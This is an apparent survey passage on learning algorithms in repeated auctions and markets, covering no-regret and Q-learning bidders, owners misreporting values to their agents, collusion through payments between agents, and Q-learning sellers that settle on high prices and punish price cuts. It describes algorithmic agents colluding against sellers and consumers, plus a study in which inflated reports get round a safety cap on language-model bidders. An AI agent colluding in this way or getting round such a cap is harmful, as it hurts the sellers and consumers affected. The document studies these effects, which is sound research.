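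Kolumbus and Nisan proved that the same thing happens with any two different values. For values of 1 and 0.5, the argument has four steps:

1. The low bidder's truthful bid never earns less than its other bids, so its probability never falls. If bids are multiples of 0.01, the low bidder has 51 options and bids 0.5 at least once in 51 auctions on average.
2. Whenever the low bidder bids 0.5, the high bidder would earn 0.5 from any bid above that and nothing from any bid below it. The high bidder's probability of bidding below 0.5 therefore shrinks exponentially, and it makes only a limited number of such bids in the whole series.
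3. When the high bidder bids above 0.5, all of the low bidder's options lose and earn 0. The rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.
4. The low bidder therefore learns from only a limited number of auctions. They make higher bids somewhat more likely, but every bid from 0 to 0.5 keeps a positive probability for good.

If each agent has only two possible bids, we can calculate where the learning stops. In each cell, the first number is the high bidder's profit and the second is the low bidder's.

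| | Low bidder bids 0.5 (true) | Low bidder bids 0 |
|---|---|---|
| High bidder bids 1 (true) | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| High bidder bids 0.25 | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |

Suppose each agent starts with equal weights and both learn slowly at the same rate. By the time the high bidder bids 1 in 90% of auctions, the low bidder bids truthfully in 63%. As the high bidder approaches 100%, the low bidder stops at about 65%, because the auctions in which untruthful bids reduce its payoff disappear. Rejections of low offers survived in the ultimatum game for the same reason, once proposers stopped making low offers.

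The no-regret guarantee still holds because, although the low bidder earns nothing in the long run, no fixed bid would have earned it more. Kolumbus and Nisan found similar behavior with another no-regret algorithm and in a two-slot version of the auction, like those search engines use. They expect smaller revenue losses in real advertising auctions, which have many bidders whose values vary.

### Lying to one's own agent

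Low prices give owners a reason to mislead their own bidding agents. Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to one owner and 0.5 to a rival. If both tell their agents the truth, the first owner always loses and earns nothing. If the first owner declares a value of 1, the agents behave as they did with values of 1 and 0.5. The first owner then wins almost every time, even though the rival values the item more, and pays 0.27 on average, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction.

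In the simulations of 50,000 auctions, the first owner's profit kept rising with the declared value. An agent with a very high declared value almost never bids below 0.5, even at the start. The rival's agent therefore learns almost nothing, so its bids stay nearly uniform between 0 and 0.5 and the average price is close to 0.25.

More generally, the price is a little over half of the value the losing owner declared. An owner can therefore profit from exaggerating as long as the rival declares somewhat less than twice the owner's true value. In the example, the rival can't profitably respond by declaring more than 1. Its agent would win, but at an average price of at least 0.5, which is all the item is worth to the rival.

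### When the winner pays its own bid

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder who bids its full value never makes a profit. But owners who use learning agents have less reason to misreport their values to them in this format. When the two values were 1 and 0.5, both of Kolumbus and Nisan's agents ended up bidding close to 0.5, so the high bidder paid almost the same price as in a truthful second-price auction.

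The low bidder keeps learning because the high bidder has a reason to reduce its bid. If the high bidder bids below 0.5, the low bidder could win at a profit, so the low bidder's higher bids gain weight. This pushes the high bidder's bid back up. The owners therefore face the outcomes of a truthful second-price auction, in which misreporting doesn't benefit them.

The proof covers mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose accumulated payoff is far behind another's. Formally, in a run of T rounds, if an action's total payoff trails another's by more than γT, the algorithm chooses it with probability at most γ, where γ tends to zero as T grows. For example, with 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.02, the algorithm chooses an action that trails by more than 200 with probability at most 2%. Multiplicative weights with a suitable learning rate is mean-based.

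Low regret alone would not be enough. Suppose two bidders who both value the item at 1 always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability, and a coin flip decides who wins. Each earns about 0.271 per auction. The best fixed bids, just above 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, would each earn about 0.27, so neither bidder has regret even though the average price is only 0.46. A mean-based learner can't settle into this outcome, but an algorithm could reach it by following an agreed schedule of bids and switching to ordinary learning only if the other bidder deviated.

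The theorem also assumes that the long-run distribution of bids settles. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that multiplicative weights doesn't need this assumption. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (2021) reports experiments in which such learners' round-by-round bids did not settle at a Nash equilibrium, although the average over time can still settle. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the result to auctions with a reserve price, the lowest bid the seller accepts. For bidders who care about price, the winning bid then approaches the larger of the reserve and the second-highest value.

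Owners can still gain by misreporting their values when there are two advertising slots, one attracting twice as many clicks as the other. Kolumbus and Nisan studied a first-price auction of this kind between two equally matched bidders. When both owners reported honestly, the seller received 31% of the total value. When they reported strategically, one exaggerated its value as much as possible, the other somewhat understated its own, and the seller's share fell to 11%.

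In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) shows that an owner's gain from lying depends on how the agent uses the report. The gain is the most the agent could have earned after any other report minus what it earns after an honest one. If the agent simply bids the declared value, its owner can't gain by lying in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction against a rival bid that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an owner with value 1 earns nothing by being honest but 0.25 on average by declaring 0.5. With Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents, owners can gain by lying in the second-price auction but not in the first-price auction.

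Dube's formula, however, holds the rival's behavior fixed. If the owner with value 0.4 reports it honestly, the rival's agent learns to bid between 0.4 and 0.5, so outbidding it would lose the owner money. Declaring a value of 1 is profitable only because it changes what the rival's agent learns.

The same formula shows how restricting an agent can encourage its owner to lie. If the best bid is half of the owner's value but a safety rule caps bids at 40% of the declared value, the owner can restore the best bid by declaring 1.25 times the true value. Dube imposed such a cap on language models from five providers and found that inflated reports earned more than honest ones with every model.

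### Changing values and early exploration

Mean-based bidders can learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions if rival bids vary enough. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) proved this for bidders who draw new values in every round and begin with a long phase of uniformly random bids. Each bidder learns separately for each value it might have.

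During the random phase, rival bids regularly fall where a false bid earns less than a truthful one, so truthful bidding builds up a lead in total payoff. Once the other bidders are truthful, their bids still vary with their values, so false bids continue to earn less. The proof shows that truthful bidding also keeps its lead between these two stages, while everyone is still learning. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, guaranteeing truthful bidding in the long run with 95% probability takes about 5.6 million random rounds. In simulations, the bidders became truthful much sooner, including some that used deep Q-learning.

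Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the difference from their own result to the random phase. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the changing values. A random phase alone can be enough if it is long enough for the learning rate. In the two-bid example, when bidding is random, the low bidder's truthful bid of 0.5 earns on average 0.125 more per round than a bid of 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, the low bidder is about 150 times as likely to bid 0.5 as 0 after 4,000 random rounds, but only 1.13 times as likely after 100.

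Changing values can keep giving bidders evidence against underbidding after exploration ends. A bidder who values the item at 0.5 will sometimes face a rival who values it at 0.3 and bids that amount. A bid of 0.2 then loses the auction and misses a profit of 0.2. The theorem assumes both changing values and exploration, so it doesn't establish that changing values alone are enough.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that fixed values are realistic for online advertising because many auctions take place every second, while an advertiser's value may stay the same for a day or a week. In their view, it matters whether the ranking of the bidders changes, because a bidder that always comes second has nothing to learn from.

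### When one bidder learns faster

Kolumbus and Nisan's proof implicitly assumes that both agents learn at the same rate. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the ratio of the low bidder's learning rate to the high bidder's. If this ratio grows without bound as the series of auctions gets longer, the low bidder learns to be truthful, because it finishes learning while the high bidder still makes low bids. If the ratio stays below some fixed limit, the low bidder continues to underbid.

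In the two-bid example, when r is the low bidder's learning rate divided by the high bidder's and both rates are small, the low bidder's final probability of bidding truthfully is

1 − 1/2^(1 + r/2).

The probability is 65% if the bidders learn at equal rates, 75% if the low bidder learns twice as fast, and 98% if it learns ten times as fast. If the low bidder learns at a tenth of the high bidder's rate, the probability barely rises above its starting value of 50%.

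A seller can't count on the right ratio of learning rates. If the owners choose their agents' learning rates before they know their values, and those values come from the same distribution, the owner with the lower value is no more likely than the other to have the faster agent. That owner also gains nothing from a faster agent, because it loses the auction either way.

Aggarwal and colleagues proved that the underbidding occurs in every deterministic truthful auction, not just the second-price auction, if the winner makes a profit under truthful bidding and the loser doesn't learn much faster than the winner. In these auctions, the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won and the loser pays nothing, so all the loser's bids earn the same once the winner has learned to bid high enough to always win.

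Underbidding also affects the choice of auction. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that under standard assumptions, a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price earns a seller the most revenue from rational bidders. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a randomised auction can earn strictly more from learning bidders.

### Making the incentive strict

The seller can restore truthful bidding by giving low bids some chance of winning. In Aggarwal and colleagues' staircase auction, the seller picks one of two bidders by a coin flip and gives that bidder the item with a probability equal to the bid. A picked bidder who bids 0.5 therefore wins half the time. One way to set the payment is for the seller to draw a random price between 0 and 1 and sell the item at that price if the bid is at least as high.

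Under this rule, a bidder with value v who bids b expects to earn

v × b/2 − b²/4.

A bidder's expected profit is highest when the bid b equals the value v, and any other bid lowers it by (v − b)²/4. A bidder with value 0.5 loses 0.0025 per auction by bidding 0.4 and 0.0625 by bidding 0. The rival's bid doesn't affect these amounts, so bidding v is strictly better than any other bid, even for someone who would always lose an ordinary auction.

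If every auction were a randomised staircase auction, the item would often go to the lower bidder or to nobody. But mixing a few of them into a series of second-price auctions is enough to make bidding truthfully strictly better than any other bid. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that all mean-based no-regret learners then learn to bid truthfully, whatever their learning rates. The same method works for any truthful auction, and the share of staircase auctions can shrink towards zero as the series gets longer.

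The seller has to choose the probability q of running a staircase auction. With standard learning rates, the bidders need on the order of √T/q auctions to become truthful. After that, the staircase auctions cost the seller on the order of qT in revenue. The two losses balance when q is about 1/T^(1/4), for a total on the order of T^(3/4). No truthful auction that stays the same throughout can do substantially better.

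The seller can do better by running only staircase auctions until the bidders are truthful and then switching to second-price auctions. Truthful bidding is weakly dominant in a second-price auction, so no other bid can catch up with it in total payoff after the switch. The seller must fix the time of the switch in advance so that bidders can't influence it.

| Seller's scheme | Growth of lost revenue | Loss over a million auctions, ignoring constants |
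|---|---|---|
| Second-price auctions only | T | 230,000 with values of 1 and 0.5 |
| A fixed mixture | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| Staircase auctions first, then second-price auctions | √T | 1,000 |

The loss is how much less revenue the seller earns than in a second-price auction with truthful bidders. The 230,000 figure comes from Kolumbus and Nisan's average price. The other two are order-of-magnitude estimates and could be far too low. The upper bound on the loss for the last scheme also grows with the square of the number of possible bids. With 100 bid levels and a million auctions, that bound is larger than all the revenue at stake.

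Learning can be slow because bidding slightly above or below one's true value barely lowers the payoff. With those numbers and Aggarwal and colleagues' learning rate, a bidder with value 0.5 would start out bidding 0.25 too low on average and would still bid about 0.07 too low after 100,000 staircase auctions.

Strict incentives also remove most of what owners gain by lying to their own agents. If the owner with value 0.4 declares 1, the rival's agent still learns to bid 0.5, so the first owner wins most auctions but pays about 0.5 for something worth 0.4. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that any remaining gain from misreporting tends to zero as the series gets longer.

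These results all assume that agents never bid above their declared values. Without that restriction, a seller who uses non-truthful auctions can extract almost the entire value of the items from learning bidders who draw new values every round. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that an algorithm is harder to exploit if it has no swap regret, meaning that it wouldn't have done better by replacing every use of one action with another. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for bidding algorithms that prevent the seller from earning substantially more than Myerson's optimal revenue, whatever auctions the seller chooses.

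### Agents that pay one another

In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), owners can instruct their agents to pay each other during the auctions. In a second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, the high bidder's agent could offer the low bidder's agent 0.01 for every bid of 0. All losing bids otherwise earn the same, so this payment makes bidding 0 strictly better than any other losing bid. The low bidder's agent learns to bid 0, and the high bidder wins at an auction price of 0.

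The high bidder's agent must also commit to its own bid, so it promises the other agent a large sum whenever it bids anything except its true value. This makes bidding that value strictly dominant, and in the long run the agent never has to pay the sum. The high bidder earns 0.99 per auction, the low bidder 0.01, and the seller nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues proved that this is approximately an equilibrium between the owners for all no-regret agents and any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ.

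Adding a few staircase auctions would probably not prevent this kind of collusion. If they make up 3% of all auctions, the low bidder loses only about 0.002 per auction by bidding 0 instead of 0.5, so a payment of 0.01 would still more than cover the loss.

First-price auctions are also vulnerable to payments between bidders. Kolumbus and colleagues found that if only the higher-value bidder can offer a payment, its best strategy is to offer the other bidder half of that bidder's value to bid 0. With values of 1 and 0.5, the offer is 0.25. The higher-value bidder's profit rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 per auction, and the lower-value bidder's rises from 0 to 0.25. The seller's revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.10 in the Nash equilibrium, which the simulated agents closely matched. When both bidders' owners can offer payments, every equilibrium leaves both owners better off and the seller worse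 off than without payments.

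## First-price auctions between Q-learning bidders

With no-regret bidders, the first-price format protected the seller's revenue better than the second-price format, which did not protect it. With Q-learning bidders, this ranking can reverse. A Q-learning bidder updates only its estimate for the bid it made, so its estimates for other bids may be out of date. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* how much revenue this can cost a seller.

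### The same equilibrium, a quarter of the revenue

Two bidders both value an item at 1 and choose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A coin flip decides ties. If both bid 0.35 in a first-price auction, each earns 0.325 on average, but one who raises its bid to 0.40 wins every time and earns 0.60. Rational bidders would outbid each other almost to the top of the grid. Banchio and Skrzypacz give 0.95 as the one-shot equilibrium in both first- and second-price auctions. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) note in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* that both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium in the first-price auction, because a bidder who raises its bid to 0.95 still earns 0.05 on average.

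Each bidder stores one value estimate per possible bid and has no other memory of past auctions. The learning rate is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99. The exploration rate starts at 2.5% and halves about every 3,500 auctions. All estimates start higher than the payoff any bid could produce, so the bidders try every bid before they settle on one.

Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. In second-price auctions, the bidders ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, the two bidders ended up making equal bids, but the amount varied between runs, and the seller's revenue averaged 0.24.

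Repeated-game theory doesn't predict this gap. On this grid, a threat to bid 0.95 forever can hold both bids at 0.05 if the discount factor is above about 0.49 in the first-price auction or 0.51 in the second-price. Taking turns to win requires a discount factor of at least 0.63 in the first-price auction but only 0.03 in the second-price, so if anything the second-price auction should be easier to collude in. In any case, bidders without memory can't carry out such threats.

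First-price bids stayed low most of the time even when exploration did not fade. Banchio and Skrzypacz held exploration at 0.1% for 100 million auctions, and the bids kept moving from one low pair to another. The bids could not settle on one pair, because a Q-learner that faces a constant low bid eventually learns to outbid it.

### Four possible explanations

Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one, and learners might be better at finding dominant strategies. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this with auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. None of these auctions has a dominant strategy, but the bidders always became competitive when the price was close to the second bid. The share of competitive runs fell gradually as more weight moved to the winner's own bid, with no sudden drop where the dominant strategy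 disappears.

Profitable deviations might also be harder to find in a first-price auction. If both bidders bid 0.35, either would profit from switching to any of the 12 higher bids in the second-price format, but only to the six from 0.40 to 0.65 in the first-price format. Banchio and Skrzypacz removed this difference by letting bidders explore only the bids directly above and below their current one, exactly one of which was profitable in either format, and the results barely changed.

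To test whether second-price bidders could sustain low bids if they found them, Banchio and Skrzypacz started the bidders in both formats with estimates that favoured bidding 0.40. With enough exploration, the second-price bidders raised their bids back to the top of the range, while the first-price bidders kept bidding low.

The remaining explanation is what happens after one bidder outbids the other. Against a rival bidding 0.30, a second-price winner pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no incentive to lower its bid. A first-price winner earns 0.65 by bidding 0.35 and only 0.20 by bidding 0.80, so it learns to bid one step above its rival. Meanwhile, the loser searches for a better bid, and the two bids next match at a lower level than they would in a second-price auction. The same incentive helps first-price bidders move away from the top of the grid. If one bidder happens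 to lower its bid from 0.95, its rival gains by lowering its own bid to one step above the new one.

To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz changed the exploration rule so that bidders sometimes chose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to the best one. Bids then tended to end below equilibrium in both first-price and second-price auctions. This is weaker evidence than the other three tests, since a rule that favours low bids could lower bids for other reasons, but it is the only change that made second-price bidders behave like first-price ones.

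### One auction with and without feedback

Suppose both bidders have been bidding 0.30, one learns to bid 0.35, and the other eventually follows. Each now wins as often as before but pays more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate approaches 35 for a permanent tie at 0.30 and 32.5 for a permanent tie at 0.35. As the estimate for 0.35 falls, it can drop below the old estimate for 0.30, making 0.30 the preferred bid again.

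The seller can interrupt this by announcing the lowest bid that would have won. A bidder can then work out what every bid would have earned and update its estimate for each one.

The table shows the Q-learning rule applied to one auction in which both bidders bid 0.35, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99. The starting estimates are made up for illustration, and the payoff from the tie is averaged over the coin flip.

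| Bid | Payoff against 0.35 | Old estimate | New estimate without feedback | New estimate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 34.4 | 34.400 | 34.388 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 34.5 | 34.499 | 34.499 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 34.3 | 34.300 | 34.323 |

Without feedback, only the middle row changes. If the bidders keep tying and don't explore, the estimate for 0.35 falls below 34.4 after about 100 auctions, and the bidder returns to 0.30. A rival with similar estimates returns at about the same time, so 0.30 pays well again. With feedback, the estimate for 0.30 falls because that bid would have lost, and the estimate for 0.40 overtakes the one for 0.35 after 11 auctions, so the bidder raises its bid to 0.40.

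In 500 simulated first-price runs with this feedback, bids rose to around 0.90, almost the competitive level. Google began giving bidders the same feedback, the minimum winning bid, in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. However, Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that algorithms that remember recent bids might use this information to coordinate, for example by taking turns. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) gives language-model bidders the same information in a similar auction.

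### Why bids don't fall to the minimum

The bidders would earn the most if both bid 0.05, but they rarely settle on that bid. While a rival is bidding at random, a bid of 0.05 almost never wins, so its estimated value drops before the two can tie at it repeatedly. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added useless negative bids to the grid, a randomly bidding rival lost to 0.05 more often, and the bidders settled on the lowest positive bids more often too. A reserve price of 0.20 had a similar effect. Bidding below it amounted to sitting out, and the remaining outcomes looked much like the original ones with the lowest bids removed.

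More competition raised first-price bids without making them fully competitive. With three learners, low bids were harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99 but reappeared at 0.999. With two learners and an outsider who bid at random between 0 and 1, the best joint bid was 0.50. The learners most often bid 0.60 or 0.65. Second-price bidders stayed at the equilibrium in both cases.

### Spontaneous coupling

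Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found the same process in a much simpler game. Alice and Bob each have $2 and can invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, which is between 1 and 2, and they split it equally whether or not both invested. If g is 1.8, they each end up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor ends up with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Keeping the money is strictly dominant, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, with investing as cooperation and keeping the money as defection.

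Two Q-learners play this game with 10% exploration. While both cooperate, each tries defection in about 5% of rounds and earns $3.80, so the estimate for defection slowly rises. If Alice switches first, Bob then earns $1.80 from cooperating and soon switches too. Both now earn about $2 from defection and play it in 95% of rounds, so their estimates for defection fall quickly. They rarely cooperate, so their estimates for cooperation hardly change and still reflect the rounds in which both cooperated. Both return to cooperation before either learns how little cooperation earns against a defector, and the cycle starts again.

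Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently, but each one's payoffs depend on the other's actions, so their errors move together. An observer might take the brief phases of defection for punishment, although neither learner has any record of what the other did.

To analyse the cycles, they let the learning steps shrink towards zero while exploration stayed fixed, and assumed that both players start with the same estimates. Lasting cooperation is then possible if the exploration rate is below

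1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 1.8, the threshold is 67% exploration, far more than anyone normally uses. Below the threshold, the starting estimates determine whether the players defect or cycle. The formula for the cycles implies that with 10% exploration, cooperation is the preferred action 99% of the time when g is 1.8 and 86% of the time when g is 1.2. When the starting estimates differ, the system can be chaotic, but in simulations the share of cooperation stayed fairly close to the formula's prediction.

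The same problem can appear in second-price auctions if the learners choose something other than the bid. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers who always bid their true values but learned which of three search keywords to bid on. Two of the keywords were the advertisers' brand names, one for each, and the third was neutral. Bidding on all three is dominant and earns each advertiser 0.3 per round if both do it. In 18 of 50 runs, they learned not to bid on each other's brand name, which earned them 0.6 each.

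### When truthful mechanisms are safe

The trap can arise only if an algorithm learns faster about the actions it prefers than about the others. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that if all estimates update at the same speed, a broad class of algorithms that includes Q-learning learns the dominant strategy in any game that has one. Choosing actions uniformly at random would equalise the speeds, but the algorithm would play badly. Counterfactual feedback equalises them without making the algorithm play badly.

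If the strategy is only weakly dominant, the proof also requires the other players to keep trying all their actions. The no-regret bidders in second-price auctions did not meet this condition, because the high bidder stopped making low bids.

First-price auctions have no dominant strategy. For such games, Banchio and Mantegazza proved the weaker result that, with equal learning speeds and little exploration, all players end up with actions that survive repeated deletion of every action strictly dominated by another single action. The players therefore learn the equilibrium if it is all that survives.

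Every mechanism in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy therefore has a feedback rule that leads these learners to report truthfully, as long as they keep exploring. Publishing all reports would work, but it would reveal private information and could help participants collude. The least revealing rule that works sends each participant a menu of the outcomes and payments that their other possible reports would have produced. In an auction for one item, the menu reduces to the minimum winning bid. If a search engine sells two advertising slots with a payment rule that makes truthful bidding dominant, a losing bidder needs to know only the two winning bids.

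### How long the low bids last

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, dispute the claim that cycles keep play away from equilibrium. They studied a class of games that includes price competition and both auction formats, and proved that as exploration becomes very rare, Q-learners without memory spend almost all their time at the one-shot equilibrium in the long run. In their account, each cycle brings the learners closer to equilibrium by lowering estimates that are too high.

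Exploration can push those estimates back up, because even for a bad action, the update adds the discounted value of the best action to the reward. Suppose a bidder's highest estimate is 34.5 and its estimate for a bid of 0.90 is 20. If it tries 0.90 against a rival at 0.35, it earns 0.10, but the estimate rises to 20.7. Xu and Zhao found that this makes the path to equilibrium resemble a random walk that usually drifts away from equilibrium at high discount factors. When they stopped even one of two simulated sellers from exploring unprofitable prices, the pair reached equilibrium in a manageable time. Without this restriction, the time required grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor.

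The two theories are compatible because Banchio and Mantegazza hold exploration fixed and shrink the learning steps, while Xu and Zhao hold the learning rate fixed and let the exploration rate approach zero. How fast bidders converge matters more to a seller than where they eventually end up. Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price results were nearly the same after 100 million auctions as after one million.

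The owners of the algorithms may not want them to reach the one-shot equilibrium. In Conjeaud (2026), *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, two owners each choose how much their Q-learner explores, in a class of games that includes first-price auctions on a grid. In every equilibrium between the owners, both earn more than in the one-shot equilibrium. The proof relies on each owner's option of never exploring. If only one owner's algorithm explores, play becomes competitive and the experiments reduce that owner's earnings, so the owner does better by switching exploration off.

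### Other algorithms and other bidders

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low bids in first-price auctions and then changed the algorithms. They ran each setting 100 times, with 500,000 auctions per run. The bidders reached equilibrium when the Q-learners' estimates started at zero instead of 100 and exploration stayed constant. They also came closer to equilibrium when the discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.99. Two Q-learners with different settings produced more revenue than two identical ones.

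Exp3, a no-regret algorithm that uses only its own payoffs, reached equilibrium quickly against a copy of itself. A Q-learner paired with Exp3 also reached equilibrium, but more slowly. Exp3 divides each payoff by the probability of the bid that earned it, so a payoff of 0.60 from a bid it makes 2% of the time counts as 30. Rare bids therefore get as much weight on average as common ones, which satisfies the condition of equal learning speed in Banchio and Mantegazza's theory.

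Most other pairings that Bichler and colleagues tried also reached equilibrium. The main exception was UCB1, an algorithm that gives a bonus to actions it has tried less often. Two UCB1 bidders kept bids low, much as the original Q-learners did. Bidders that used Exp3 and drew new values in every auction also learned the equilibrium strategies. Bichler and colleagues conclude that collusion is the exception and is unlikely in real advertising markets, where algorithms differ and conditions change.

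Another reason first-price auctions might bring in less money is that firms bidding for advertisers often maximise return on investment (profit divided by cost) instead of profit. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reserve price is 0.05. In the first-price equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.50 if it maximises profit but only 0.25 if it maximises return on investment. In a second-price auction, it bids 1 in either case. Low first-price bids in real data are therefore not enough to show that the algorithms have colluded or failed to learn.

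Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten features of the auction and the algorithms at once. With Q-learners and constant values, the auction format made almost no difference to revenue on average, while the number of bidders had an effect of about 11% of mean revenue. That average covers many combinations of settings, including some in which bidders update all their estimates, so it doesn't contradict the large revenue gap between formats in Banchio and Skrzypacz's setting. But it shows that the gap is not typical of Q-learning.

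The effect of the format also depended on the type of algorithm. First-price auctions earned less than second-price auctions when bidders used contextual bandits, which predict payoffs from information about each auction. They earned more when bidders used budget pacing, which scales bids up or down to spread a fixed budget over time. Rawat notes that the large advertising platforms mostly use pacing, so a seller who chose a format based on Q-learning experiments could pick the wrong one.

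## Q-learning sellers that settle on high prices

The Q-learning bidders in first-price auctions had no memory, so they could not respond to a rival's last bid. Calvano and colleagues gave Q-learning sellers a memory of last period's prices and tested whether these sellers would find the high-price equilibria of the repeated game by trial and error.

### A market with two sellers

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period, both set a price at the same time, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of customers is

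e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) times that share. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Economists call this logit demand. A seller who charges slightly more than its rival loses some of its customers, but not all of them.

If the sellers met only once, both would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. The profits in this table are calculated from the formula.

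| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.47 (one-shot equilibrium) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| First 1.62, second 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.236 |
| Both 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| First 1.66, second 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

Calvano and colleagues measure how far sellers get from competition towards monopoly by their profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − one-shot equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − one-shot equilibrium profit).

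The profit gain is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.3230, and the profit gain is (0.3230 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.87.

The sellers choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. They have no information about demand and can't communicate. Each seller's state consists of the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. A seller keeps an estimate for each price in each state, which makes 3,375 estimates. The discount factor is 0.95. In period t, each seller picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), so both start by choosing at random, and a smaller β means longer exploration.

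Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 learning rates and 100 values of β. They treated a session as finished when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point.

### Profit gains of 70% to 90%

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% at every point on this grid of settings. Final prices were almost always supracompetitive, meaning above the one-shot equilibrium price, but they rarely reached the monopoly price.

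In the middle of the grid, strategies took 850,000 periods on average to stabilise, which is 97 years if a period lasts an hour. With more exploration, they took several million periods. A seller can't settle on a strategy while its rival is still experimenting, and at the midpoint value of β, each seller still sets a random price 14% of the time after 200,000 periods. Profits began to rise well before the strategies stabilised.

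Calvano and colleagues looked more closely at a setting in which the sellers try each of the 3,375 combinations about 20 times through random exploration alone. The average gain there was 85%. In 64% of sessions, both sellers settled on constant prices, though the two prices often differed. In the rest, their prices cycled, usually between two levels.

They then held one seller's final strategy fixed and calculated the other's best reply to it. In 50.5% of sessions, both sellers were playing a best reply along the path that prices followed, so the outcome was a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the other sessions, the sellers were usually close. Across all sessions, switching to its best reply would have raised a seller's long-run profit by only 0.2% on average. The sessions that reached an exact equilibrium had the same average profit gain as the rest, so failure to optimise does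 not explain the high prices.

The sellers did much worse at planning for situations that no longer came up. They very rarely learned a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every strategy is a best reply after any history, including histories that never occur in play.

### Which prediction failed

The sellers did not settle on the one-shot equilibrium price of 1.47, but the theory of repeated games doesn't predict that sellers this patient will. Suppose both charge the monopoly price and threaten to charge 1.47 forever if either undercuts. A seller who cuts its price to 1.66 earns 0.412 instead of 0.337 for one period, then 0.223 instead of 0.337 in every later period. The threat deters undercutting if the discount factor is above about 0.39, and here it is 0.95.

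Charging 1.47 in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many pricing patterns in between. The failure therefore comes as much from the game having many equilibria as from the learners missing equilibrium. A designer who had analysed only one period would still have got the price badly wrong.

Two variations support this reading. When Calvano and colleagues removed the sellers' memory, no strategy could respond to a price cut, and prices came close to the one-shot equilibrium. When they kept the memory but lowered the discount factor to 0.35, too low for the threat to work, the gain dropped to 16%. Most of that gain could come from the price grid, which doesn't contain the exact equilibrium price. If both sellers settled on the nearest price above it, their gain would be about 12%. At even lower discount factors, the gain rose slightly, which theory doesn't predict.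 Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect of the learning rule, in which a lower discount factor also makes new experience count for more.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders kept their bids low without any memory, so Q-learners can also end up far from the one-shot equilibrium without threats.

### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether undercutting was profitable by letting the sellers finish learning, forcing one to cut its price for one period, and then letting both return to their learned strategies.

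Suppose both sellers have settled on a price of 1.78, one of the more common outcomes. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns 0.032 more in that period. In the next period, its rival lowers its own price by about 13% on average, to roughly 1.54, however large the original cut was. The first seller also charges a low price, just above its rival's. If both charge about 1.55, each earns 0.07 less than at 1.78, so one period at that price is enough to outweigh the gain. In most cases, prices take five to seven periods to recover. Cutting the price was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average.

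After one seller made a small price cut, both sellers priced below the reduced price. If prices were simply drifting back to their usual level, they would not fall further first, so Calvano and colleagues interpret the response as punishment, though other researchers dispute this. The sellers never learned to keep prices low forever after a cut. They experimented so often that one would soon have cut its price by accident, leaving both stuck at the low price.

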